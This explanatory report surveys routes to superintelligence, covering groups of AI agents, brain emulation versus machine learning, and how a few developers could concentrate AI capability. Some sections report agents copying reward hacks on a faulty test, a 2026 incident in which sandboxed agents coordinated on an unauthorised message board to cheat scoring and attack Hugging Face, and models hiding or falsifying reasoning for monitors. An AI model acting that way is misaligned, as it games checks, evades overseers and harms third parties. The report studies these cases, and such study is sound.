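| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
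| 1 million | 0.1% | 32% | 71% |

If the correlation between members' errors (ρ) is 0.5, a group of a million is barely better than a group of ten. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so their errors are probably highly correlated, though the correlation must vary a lot between tasks.

Copies do better when they can check their answers. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and 500 have a more than 99% chance. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, every copy may lack it.

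Human groups gain from having more people and from having specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because it may consist only of giving the same model different instructions. In that case, most of the gain comes from doing many things at once. They consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve. Agents that learned from different experience, or came from different developers, would probably make a better group, but they would be harder to coordinate than copies, which share more aims and knowledge.

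### One owner or an open market

Who has control would differ greatly between these two kinds of group. If one developer runs a million copies of its own model, its managers can decide what the copies work on, inspect their records and switch them off. The developer is also the obvious party to hold responsible for any harm. Whoever controls the company then holds all the group's power.

An open market of agents from many makers would spread that power more widely, but it would be harder to monitor. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but no company is responsible for testing what thousands of agents can do together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve and looking for stable clusters of agents that work together unusually closely, which would require records from many competing companies. If the group's ability rose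 gradually, there might also be no clear date when AGI arrived.

Responsibility would be harder to assign too. Suppose an agent gives bad advice because a second agent misread a document that a third had chosen. Each owner could reasonably blame the others. Company law deals with a similar problem by making the firm liable for what its employees do together, but an open market has no such firm. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an identity that it cannot forge, tied to a legal owner, and making agents put down a deposit before they take on risky work. The owner would lose the deposit if the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

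The makers of the underlying models would still have much more power than others in such a market, because they could change how their models behave or cut off customers. A market in which thousands of companies rented the same few models would therefore be less open than it looked. Makers of open-weight models would have less control, since they cannot recall a file that other people have copied.

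The coordinating layer is the software that finds agents, assigns them work and handles payment. Its operator might have even more power, because it could favour its own agents, exclude a rival and see much of what everybody was doing. Safeguards could add to this power, because a register of agents and an emergency brake both need someone to run them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the group of agents itself, could capture these central systems and disable them or use them as weapons. The operator would probably have the most control over the market if many models could do the same work, but if only a few could, the makers of those models would have the stronger position.

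It is also possible that nobody would be in control. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as a single agent if we can predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. Its example is a common design for AI that learns from rewards, in which one part, the critic, only predicts the reward an action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part directly pursues the reward, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did. A market of agents could similarly come to pursue a goal that none of the agents' owners chose, though the two-part example shows only that this is possible.

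### How cheating spread in experiments

Agents that behave well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counted once for each round they took part in. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Their instructions told them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

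In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked each program as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose record contained only honest work | 4% |
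| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had checked the teammate's cheat and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| On a new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation | 70% |
| On a new problem with an empty record, after seeing no cheat earlier | 32% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of team members did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission to cheat. They could also learn a working method from the record, which would help explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

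Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. With the same warning, 82% cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

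The effect of a bad example varied widely by model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A market with several kinds of model might therefore contain some that resist a bad example, while a group of copies of one model would either mostly resist or mostly give in.

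These experiments are strong evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they will behave together. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and most experiments began with a planted cheat. They also measured imitation rather than intelligence, since the agents were copying a trick that one of them could manage alone.

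### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

A real incident in July 2026 involved much more cooperation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had placed in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

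The agents shared discoveries, worked on joint projects for days and passed unfinished work to each other. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. This resembles what Shulman predicted for copies of a person who cared more about a shared cause than about survival, although the agents may not have cared about being stopped.

The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself against its owner's wishes, even if nobody designed it to. It does not show that the group was superintelligent. It was not an experiment, so there is no way to tell how much a single agent could have done with the same computing time. The investigators found only rare signs of intent to deceive people, but they looked almost entirely at one week of activity and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

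The incident also makes it harder to rely on Drexler's view that collusion between AI systems is easily disrupted. But most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, and a mixture of models from different makers might have cooperated less.

OpenAI owned all the agents, which should have made them easier to control than agents in an open market. But single ownership had not kept them apart. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Single ownership did help the investigators afterwards, because OpenAI could give them about 1,300 transcripts from its own systems.

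## Would some routes be safer than others?

Some routes would probably be safer than others if they arrived first, but trying to speed them up could still make things worse. Emulations and enhanced people would start out with human motives, while a trained model might not. However, emulation research might produce brain-like AI first, and even if either route succeeded, people would still face the risks of building a more powerful AI later.

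### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He called this strategy differential technological development. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons.

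Scientists often object that holding back a field is futile, because somebody will eventually develop whatever is possible and useful. Bostrom answers, in passages collected in *Differential technological development*, that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He adds that researchers almost never raise this objection when a government offers them more money, though it would apply equally well. A country can have a selfish reason for the double standard, since it keeps the benefits of an invention while the whole world shares the harm.

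*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) uses clean energy as an example of how managing the timing of technologies can reduce harm. Their earlier working paper, *Differential technology development*, distinguishes technologies that reduce another technology's risks from safer substitutes for it. Cheap solar power is a good substitute for coal because it removes much of the reason to burn it. Emulation would be a poor substitute for AI because people who had emulations would still want AI, which would probably be cheaper and more capable. The case for emulation therefore depends mainly on whether it would help people to handle AI.

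It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds that some well-informed people consider brain-computer interfaces obviously protective because they might help people keep up with AI, while others see them as a way for companies or governments to dominate their users. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence itself as protective because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, and recommends that independent groups regularly reassess which technologies are protective.

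### Bostrom's case on emulation

In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom preferred AI designed from mathematical first principles to brain-like AI, partly because its builders would have to understand it better. He compared the difference to that between working out exam answers yourself and copying them from a classmate.

Emulation copies even more, but it might copy a person's good character too. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes on Bostrom's book, summarises three possible safety advantages and his doubts about them. People already know a lot about how human minds perform, though this would help less once somebody edited the copy. Emulations might inherit human values, but a copy could be good enough to do paid work before it was accurate enough to keep its original's character, and humans are often not very nice. Emulations might also take longer to become superintelligent,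 giving people more time to react. Bostrom wasn't sure they would be slower, and he thought a slow change would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered a danger in itself.

He also worried that the research would produce brain-like AI before it succeeded. That AI would have neither a particular person's character nor a design its builders fully understood.

If emulation came first, AI would probably follow, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. If AI came first and went well, emulation could arrive later without adding much risk, because something more powerful would already be in charge. But Bostrom saw reasons why the AI transition might be milder if it came after emulation. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller lead over the minds trying to control it. The leading emulation group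 might also extend its lead enough to develop AI with little interference from rivals.

Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubted that humans could solve the control problem unaided.

### Eth's reply

The applied physicist Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted that there would be two transitions but argued that it would still be better for emulation to come first. His main reason was that emulated people would be better than we are at making AI safe. Society could choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to copy, and the copies could think much faster than living researchers. If such a team could not build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less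 likely to.

Emulations could also help teach AI human values, because fast-thinking copies could give it far more examples and feedback in the same time. Eth expected mistakes with emulations to be easier to survive, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and brains tolerate small disturbances. A single bad emulation would not immediately threaten everyone, since the world already had 7 billion human-level minds and none had taken over.

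Some of this looks less convincing now. Eth relied on Robin Hanson's estimate of how fast emulations could think, which is far faster than data-centre chips seem to allow. Small errors in the copied brain's learning rules might also change its character over time. Eth himself noted that market competition could lead owners to copy the most profitable workers rather than the most ethical ones, and could tighten the race to build AI.

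Eth considered three possibilities and agreed with Bostrom that brain-like AI was the most dangerous. He drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve plotted against how closely an AI resembles a brain. Safety falls at first because more brain-like designs are messier and harder to align. It rises steeply only when the likeness is close enough to carry over human values. A project that aims for emulation and stops short could therefore end up at the most dangerous point on the curve.

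For this reason, Eth supported speeding up emulation only if that did not raise the chance of brain-like AI coming first. He suggested developing tiny probes to record what happens inside neurons in a living brain. He thought emulation would need this detail, while brain-like AI might need only general principles. The probes would also help brain-like AI, but Eth expected the two technologies to arrive close together, so a modest push for emulation could reverse their order. That timing is doubtful today, because Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could arrive in as little as five years, while even the optimistic forecast for human emulation is the late 2040s.

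The contrast between tidy AI and messy brain-like AI has also weakened, because nobody designs today's models from first principles either. Brain-like AI might still be harder to align, but the difference may be smaller than Bostrom and Eth assumed.

### Two transitions with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to superintelligent AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 5% risk, and emulated researchers then reduce the risk of the later AI transition to 12%. The world has to survive both transitions, so its chance of surviving is 0.95 × 0.88, or 83.6%. The total risk is 16.4%, which makes emulation first the better choice.

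If there is also a 30% chance that the research produces brain-like AI before anyone completes an emulation, and brain-like AI carries a 35% risk, the total risk becomes 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 16.4%, or about 22%. Going straight to AI is then safer. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Assumptions | Total risk of pursuing emulation | Compared with 20% for AI directly |
|---|---|---|
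| No leak | 16.4% | Better |
| 10% chance of a leak | 18.3% | Better |
| 30% chance of a leak | 22.0% | Worse |
| 30% chance of a leak, but brain-like AI carries only a 20% risk | 17.5% | Better |
| 30% chance of a leak, but the later AI transition carries only an 8% risk | 19.3% | Slightly better |

With the original risks, the two choices are equally risky when the chance of a leak is about 19%. The example also assumes that the emulation project produces something before ordinary AI arrives. If ordinary AI arrives first, the risk stays at about 20%. The risk falls by 3.6 percentage points if emulation comes first, and rises by 15 if brain-like AI does. Extra funding therefore reduces risk only if it raises the chance of emulation coming first more than four times as much as it raises the chance of brain-like AI coming first.

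Nobody can measure any of these inputs. There are no past transitions to superintelligence to count, and the risk of the later AI transition depends on whose brains people copy and how the copies behave. How often neuroscience has improved AI is a poor guide to the chance of a leak, because a leak could come from a rare breakthrough like the one Byrnes expects. The 2026 memo that estimated emulation's running costs also calculated that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, but that figure reflects neuroscience's small average contribution to AI progress.

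People who agree that emulation would be safer can still disagree about whether to pursue it. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reported an informal 2009 poll in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. But a different workshop, in 2011, tentatively concluded that people should not speed up emulation technology. According to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the deciding reason was that speeding it up would probably bring superintelligence sooner.

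The 2011 group was also pessimistic about AI built from scratch, putting the chance of a good outcome at about 14% if it came first. A leak into brain-like AI could not make odds that poor much worse, so the group's objection had to be about timing.

### How long would AI have to wait?

Shorter forecasts for AGI have made some researchers more interested in emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought together about thirty people to consider speeding up its development. The organisers thought this could work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and the effort did not create other serious risks. They noted that researchers still disagreed about whether the neuroscience involved would help AI more than it helped safety. Since then, rapid progress in machine learning has made the first condition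 less likely to hold.

The 2026 memo argues that emulation could reduce the risk from AI only if countries halted AI development for long enough to build and use emulations. Otherwise, emulations would arrive after AGI, cost more and soon fall behind.

It uses a simple model to estimate the value of starting early. Suppose a halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation would take *T* months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed during those last Δ months:

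chance that the earlier finish matters ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

The chance is highest when *h* is 1/*T*, meaning that the halt lasts on average as long as emulation takes. It then equals Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The chance is lower for a much stronger halt, which will last long enough anyway, and for a much weaker one, which will collapse too soon in either case.

The memo estimates that emulation might take 12 months with AGI doing the research, and that spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 of those months. That gives at most a 0.9% chance that the money makes the decisive difference, if emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a suitable halt. The memo guesses that the chance of both is only about 1%, so the overall chance is less than one in 10,000.

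That result assumes that AGI does most of the research. If a halt also stopped the AI systems that would do it, emulation might take 20 years, and early funding might shorten that by two years. With these invented numbers, the same model gives a chance of nearly 4%, before accounting for how likely a halt is. Early research is worth much more if a halt comes before AGI than after it.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41* describes the plan as a deal between the United States and China and calls its premise absurd. If such a deal held but still let researchers use AGI, they could have time to emulate a human brain. Without AGI's help, even the optimistic forecast puts emulation after 2040.

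A halt would favour emulation only if working on it were a better use of those years than learning to align AI directly. Emulation research might also supply the idea for brain-like AI. Governments could enforce a halt by watching large data centres, but if Byrnes is right, a small group could train brain-like AI on a few chips, making it the kind of AI a halt would be least able to stop.

Genetic enhancement seems much less likely than brain scanning to reveal a new learning algorithm. But Bostrom's proposal to enhance people first, so that they could oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence, depends even more on delay. A child born in 2028 from a selected embryo would be only 12 in 2040. A halt would have to last about 25 years for such children to become experienced researchers, and longer if it had to wait for methods stronger than today's embryo selection.

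### The routes side by side

The routes differ in more than their order, and the table gives rough judgements of how. "Speed of arrival" means how quickly a route could go from obvious early success to superintelligence.

| Route | Scarce input | Number of capable actors | Visibility | Speed of arrival | Knowledge of motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Chips, electricity and money | A few frontier developers | High for data centres, low for algorithms and internal models | Years, or less with recursive improvement | Limited, because training shapes motives indirectly |
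| Brain-like AI | A scientific insight | Possibly tens of thousands once the method is known | Very low before the discovery | Perhaps under two years | Poor, unless someone finds a reliable reward function |
| Whole-brain emulation | Brain scans, neuron models and chips | A few governments and large companies | High during a human scan | Possibly sudden once a copy works | Good for a faithful copy, weaker after errors or edits |
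| Enhancement of people | Time and reliable biological methods | Many clinics for embryo selection, few for stronger methods | Moderate | Decades | Fairly good, since the motives are ordinary human ones |
| Groups of AI agents | Capable models and coordinating software | A few developers, or thousands of firms in an open market | Low in an open market | Gradual or sudden | Poor, because groups can behave differently from their members |
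| Groups of people | Better institutions and communication | Many | High | Very slow | Familiar but mixed |

How safe emulation would be depends on which part of the technology matures last. *Superintelligence 27* questions whether emulation would bring a slower transition, since its progress could be unusually abrupt. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports Bostrom's point that the order in which scanning, computer hardware and brain modelling mature affects how much warning people get. If hardware came last, the first copies would probably be slow and expensive, and everyone could watch them improve. If brain modelling came last, the scans and hardware could already be available, and an owner might start many copies at once.

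Accidents are less likely if people understand a superintelligence's motives well or if it arrives slowly, because either gives them a better chance of noticing a problem and correcting it. The risk of concentrated power depends more on how many actors can build a superintelligence and whether the first to do so can keep others out.

### Fewer accidents, more concentrated power

Bostrom counted the emulation leader's longer lead as a possible safety advantage over machine learning, because a group without close rivals could develop AI more carefully. But the longer lead could also make emulation more dangerous, because everyone else would depend on that group's intentions. Even if the copied person was kind, the emulation's owner would control the hardware and the saved copies.

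This could change which route is safer overall. Ignoring the leak, emulation first carries a 16.4% risk of catastrophe, and going directly to AI carries 20%. If, to invent two more figures, a small group seizes lasting control in 10% of the futures that survive the emulation path but only 5% of those that survive the direct one, the total risk of either bad outcome is 24.8% with emulation first and 24.0% without it. Emulation first is then the worse choice overall, even though it is still better at avoiding accidents.

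If tens of thousands of groups could build brain-like AI, the first would struggle to keep a monopoly, but each additional builder would add another chance of a serious mistake. *Superintelligence 27* describes a similar trade-off in Bostrom's view of computer hardware. Cheaper, more plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance, but he expected them to care less about safety.

Human enhancement looks better on both counts if access is broad and no state tries to control the children. Enhanced people would have many different aims, and nobody could copy them. But this route would take far longer than AI.

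On the machine learning route, safety rules are easier to enforce because there are few frontier developers. But those companies would hold most of the world's AI capability, and a rule that kept new competitors out for safety reasons would strengthen their position.

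## How could a few developers come to hold most of the capability?

A few developers could come to hold most of the world's AI capability without any of them planning it. Rising costs would reduce the number of competitors, and the remaining developers would keep their methods and strongest models to themselves. Those models would do more and more of each developer's work, so fewer people would know what the developer could do. All of these changes have begun to some extent. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, is the main force against this concentration and has so far kept most visible leads down to months.

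### The price of competing

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* takes these estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Cost growth has slowed a little. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a pace that would have raised the record about eighteenfold since GPT-4. The paper forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

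The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The spending in that quarter would pay for more than ten runs at the record price. Much of the money goes to serving customers and to experiments that help researchers plan the final run. A newcomer who borrowed enough for one large run would still lack the results of those experiments.

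Revenue also makes it harder to catch up, because a developer with many customers can spend the revenue on a better model, which attracts more customers. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

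Some of the companies that train the best models are tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
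| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These gaps are smaller than they look because all the developers are growing so fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was about nine months behind. Anthropic has still trained models that match or beat OpenAI's, so a moderate advantage in chips does not determine who has the best models.

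A developer that rents chips shares control of them with their owner. A cloud company that needed its chips for its own models could stop renting them to a rival, although the rival could look for another supplier. SpaceX, for example, now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

Frontier developers still use a minority of the world's AI chips, so a leader can grow quickly by renting more. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as factories made new chips, and a late entrant would find little left to rent.

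### Secret methods and fewer insiders

A leader can keep its advantage for longer if rivals don't know how it got there, because a rival that knew the results of the leader's experiments could skip the failures. Epoch AI looked for signs that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were learning from the leaders. If they were, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, so the question remains open.

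Developers now hide their models' written reasoning as well as their algorithms, because rivals can use that reasoning as training material. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* lists the growing practice of obscuring this reasoning among the obstacles Chinese developers face.

Secrets are easier to keep when few people know them. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In May, Epoch AI put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. The revenue figures partly reflect soaring demand, so they don't prove that AI is replacing staff, but they do show that a company can earn very large revenues with relatively few people.

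A company that needs thousands of engineers has thousands of people who might take its methods to a rival, refuse an order or talk to a regulator. If AI did nearly all the work, a few dozen people might be enough to run the company, leaving fewer people to notice a problem. Small groups already make some important judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research.

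People whose job was to raise objections have also been leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams.

### Models the public cannot use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. It matters more as AI does more of the research, because a company can benefit from its best model without selling it to anyone. Three episodes in 2026 brought the practice to public attention.

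In April, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that more than 40 organisations received it to check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a programme called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, expected other developers to release comparable models within 6 to 18 months. *Particularly dangerous* (Kutuzov, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced its own restricted model about a week after Anthropic.

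In August, Anthropic's risk report mentioned an unreleased "Model 2". Extracts in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describe it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, working with agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The company was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

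*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

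OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. The sources were anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But neither company disputed that it has stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic had already demonstrated one, an unreleased research version of Claude that produced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

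### Withheld for safety or for advantage?

A company may withhold a model to prevent harm, giving up sales, or to use the model while its competitors cannot. Outsiders see much the same thing in both cases: a warning, a short list of approved users and continued work inside the company.

Evidence about why a developer limits access to a model can be mixed, as it is for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The danger was real, since in tests the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic also shared the model with Google, a direct competitor, which a company interested only in its lead would be unlikely to do. But according to leaked drafts described in an article by The Decoder, the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. A company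 short of chips has a reason to limit access even to a harmless model.

Exclusivity is also good marketing. According to *Release tension* (2026), JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and a few days later the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could join. AInauten's *Too powerful for the public* reports that sceptics dismissed the restriction as hype meant to attract investment. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so an impressive warning could help them.

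Public documents can't settle the matter, because evidence of danger is often commercially valuable too. Anthropic gave this as one reason for redacting METR's November assessment. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some passages because they could aid misuse and others because they were commercially sensitive. Readers can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction. METR saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gives some assurance.

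At least for some risks, whether a company restricts its own staff's use of a model is a better guide to its motives than its announcements. A company worried that criminals will misuse a model can reasonably keep using it internally. But if it believed the model deceives the people in charge of it, it would restrict internal use too, because that would also be dangerous. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, it later planned to release Astra broadly but limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

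Anthropic, by contrast, did not present Model 2 as too dangerous to release. It used the model heavily, which was consistent with its explanation but still gave it a tool its rivals lacked. A developer that withholds a model purely for safety, while using it for research, moves ahead just as quickly as one that withholds it to gain an advantage.

The same decisions put a few people in charge of access. Anthropic's managers chose the organisations that received Mythos Preview, and a bank left off the list could not appeal. Federal officials have begun to influence these choices too, through a voluntary review whose details are not public. Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One investor, Mark Pincus, complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

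### How capabilities spread

Competition between the leading developers has kept the lead among released models very short. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight days later Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. But an index of released models can't show how far apart the two companies' best internal models are.

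Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. The table's estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from the British government's AI institute as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and from Tom's Hardware.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
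| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | General ability, Chinese models | Up to 9 months expected |

The lag seems to be growing, although the methods differ and the last figure is partly a forecast. The size of the lag also depends on what people measure. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how long ago a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's level, but not how long open-weight models would take to reach Fable 5's.

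Epoch AI's own figures raise the same difficulty. It described open models' four-month lag in early 2026 as a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months therefore fairly describes how quickly open models were following, but it may make the difference in ability sound smaller than it was.

Individual releases can still come close to the frontier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with weights for anyone to download. In Moonshot's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably overstate how well K3 compares.

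One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Anthropic links nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The White House has accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, as Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to design changes.

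Defences against distillation work to some extent. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed both companies down. Moonshot responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A developer can't guard its competitors' models, so followers can keep distilling unless all the leaders guard theirs about equally well. A model that nobody outside the company can use is much harder to distil, which gives internal deployment a second advantage.

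People also carry knowledge between companies. Moonshot's founder previously worked at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A departing researcher can't legally take the code, but can remember which ideas worked and which wasted months of work. Less knowledge would spread this way if AI made most of the discoveries and only a few people understood them.

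Theft could spread a capability faster than any of these. Kutuzov cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic can cut off an intruder who is using the model on its servers, but it could not recall stolen weights. A thief with the weights and enough chips to run the model would have the leader's current ability, but might not be able to build the next model.

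Cheaper computing helps everyone reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming PC matched the best models from a year or less earlier. It also projects that by 2030 tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, above its rough estimate for GPT-5. But demand is growing faster than costs are falling, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, so total spending keeps rising. The newest abilities can therefore become more expensive to produce even as last year's become widely available.

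### Chip rules cut both ways

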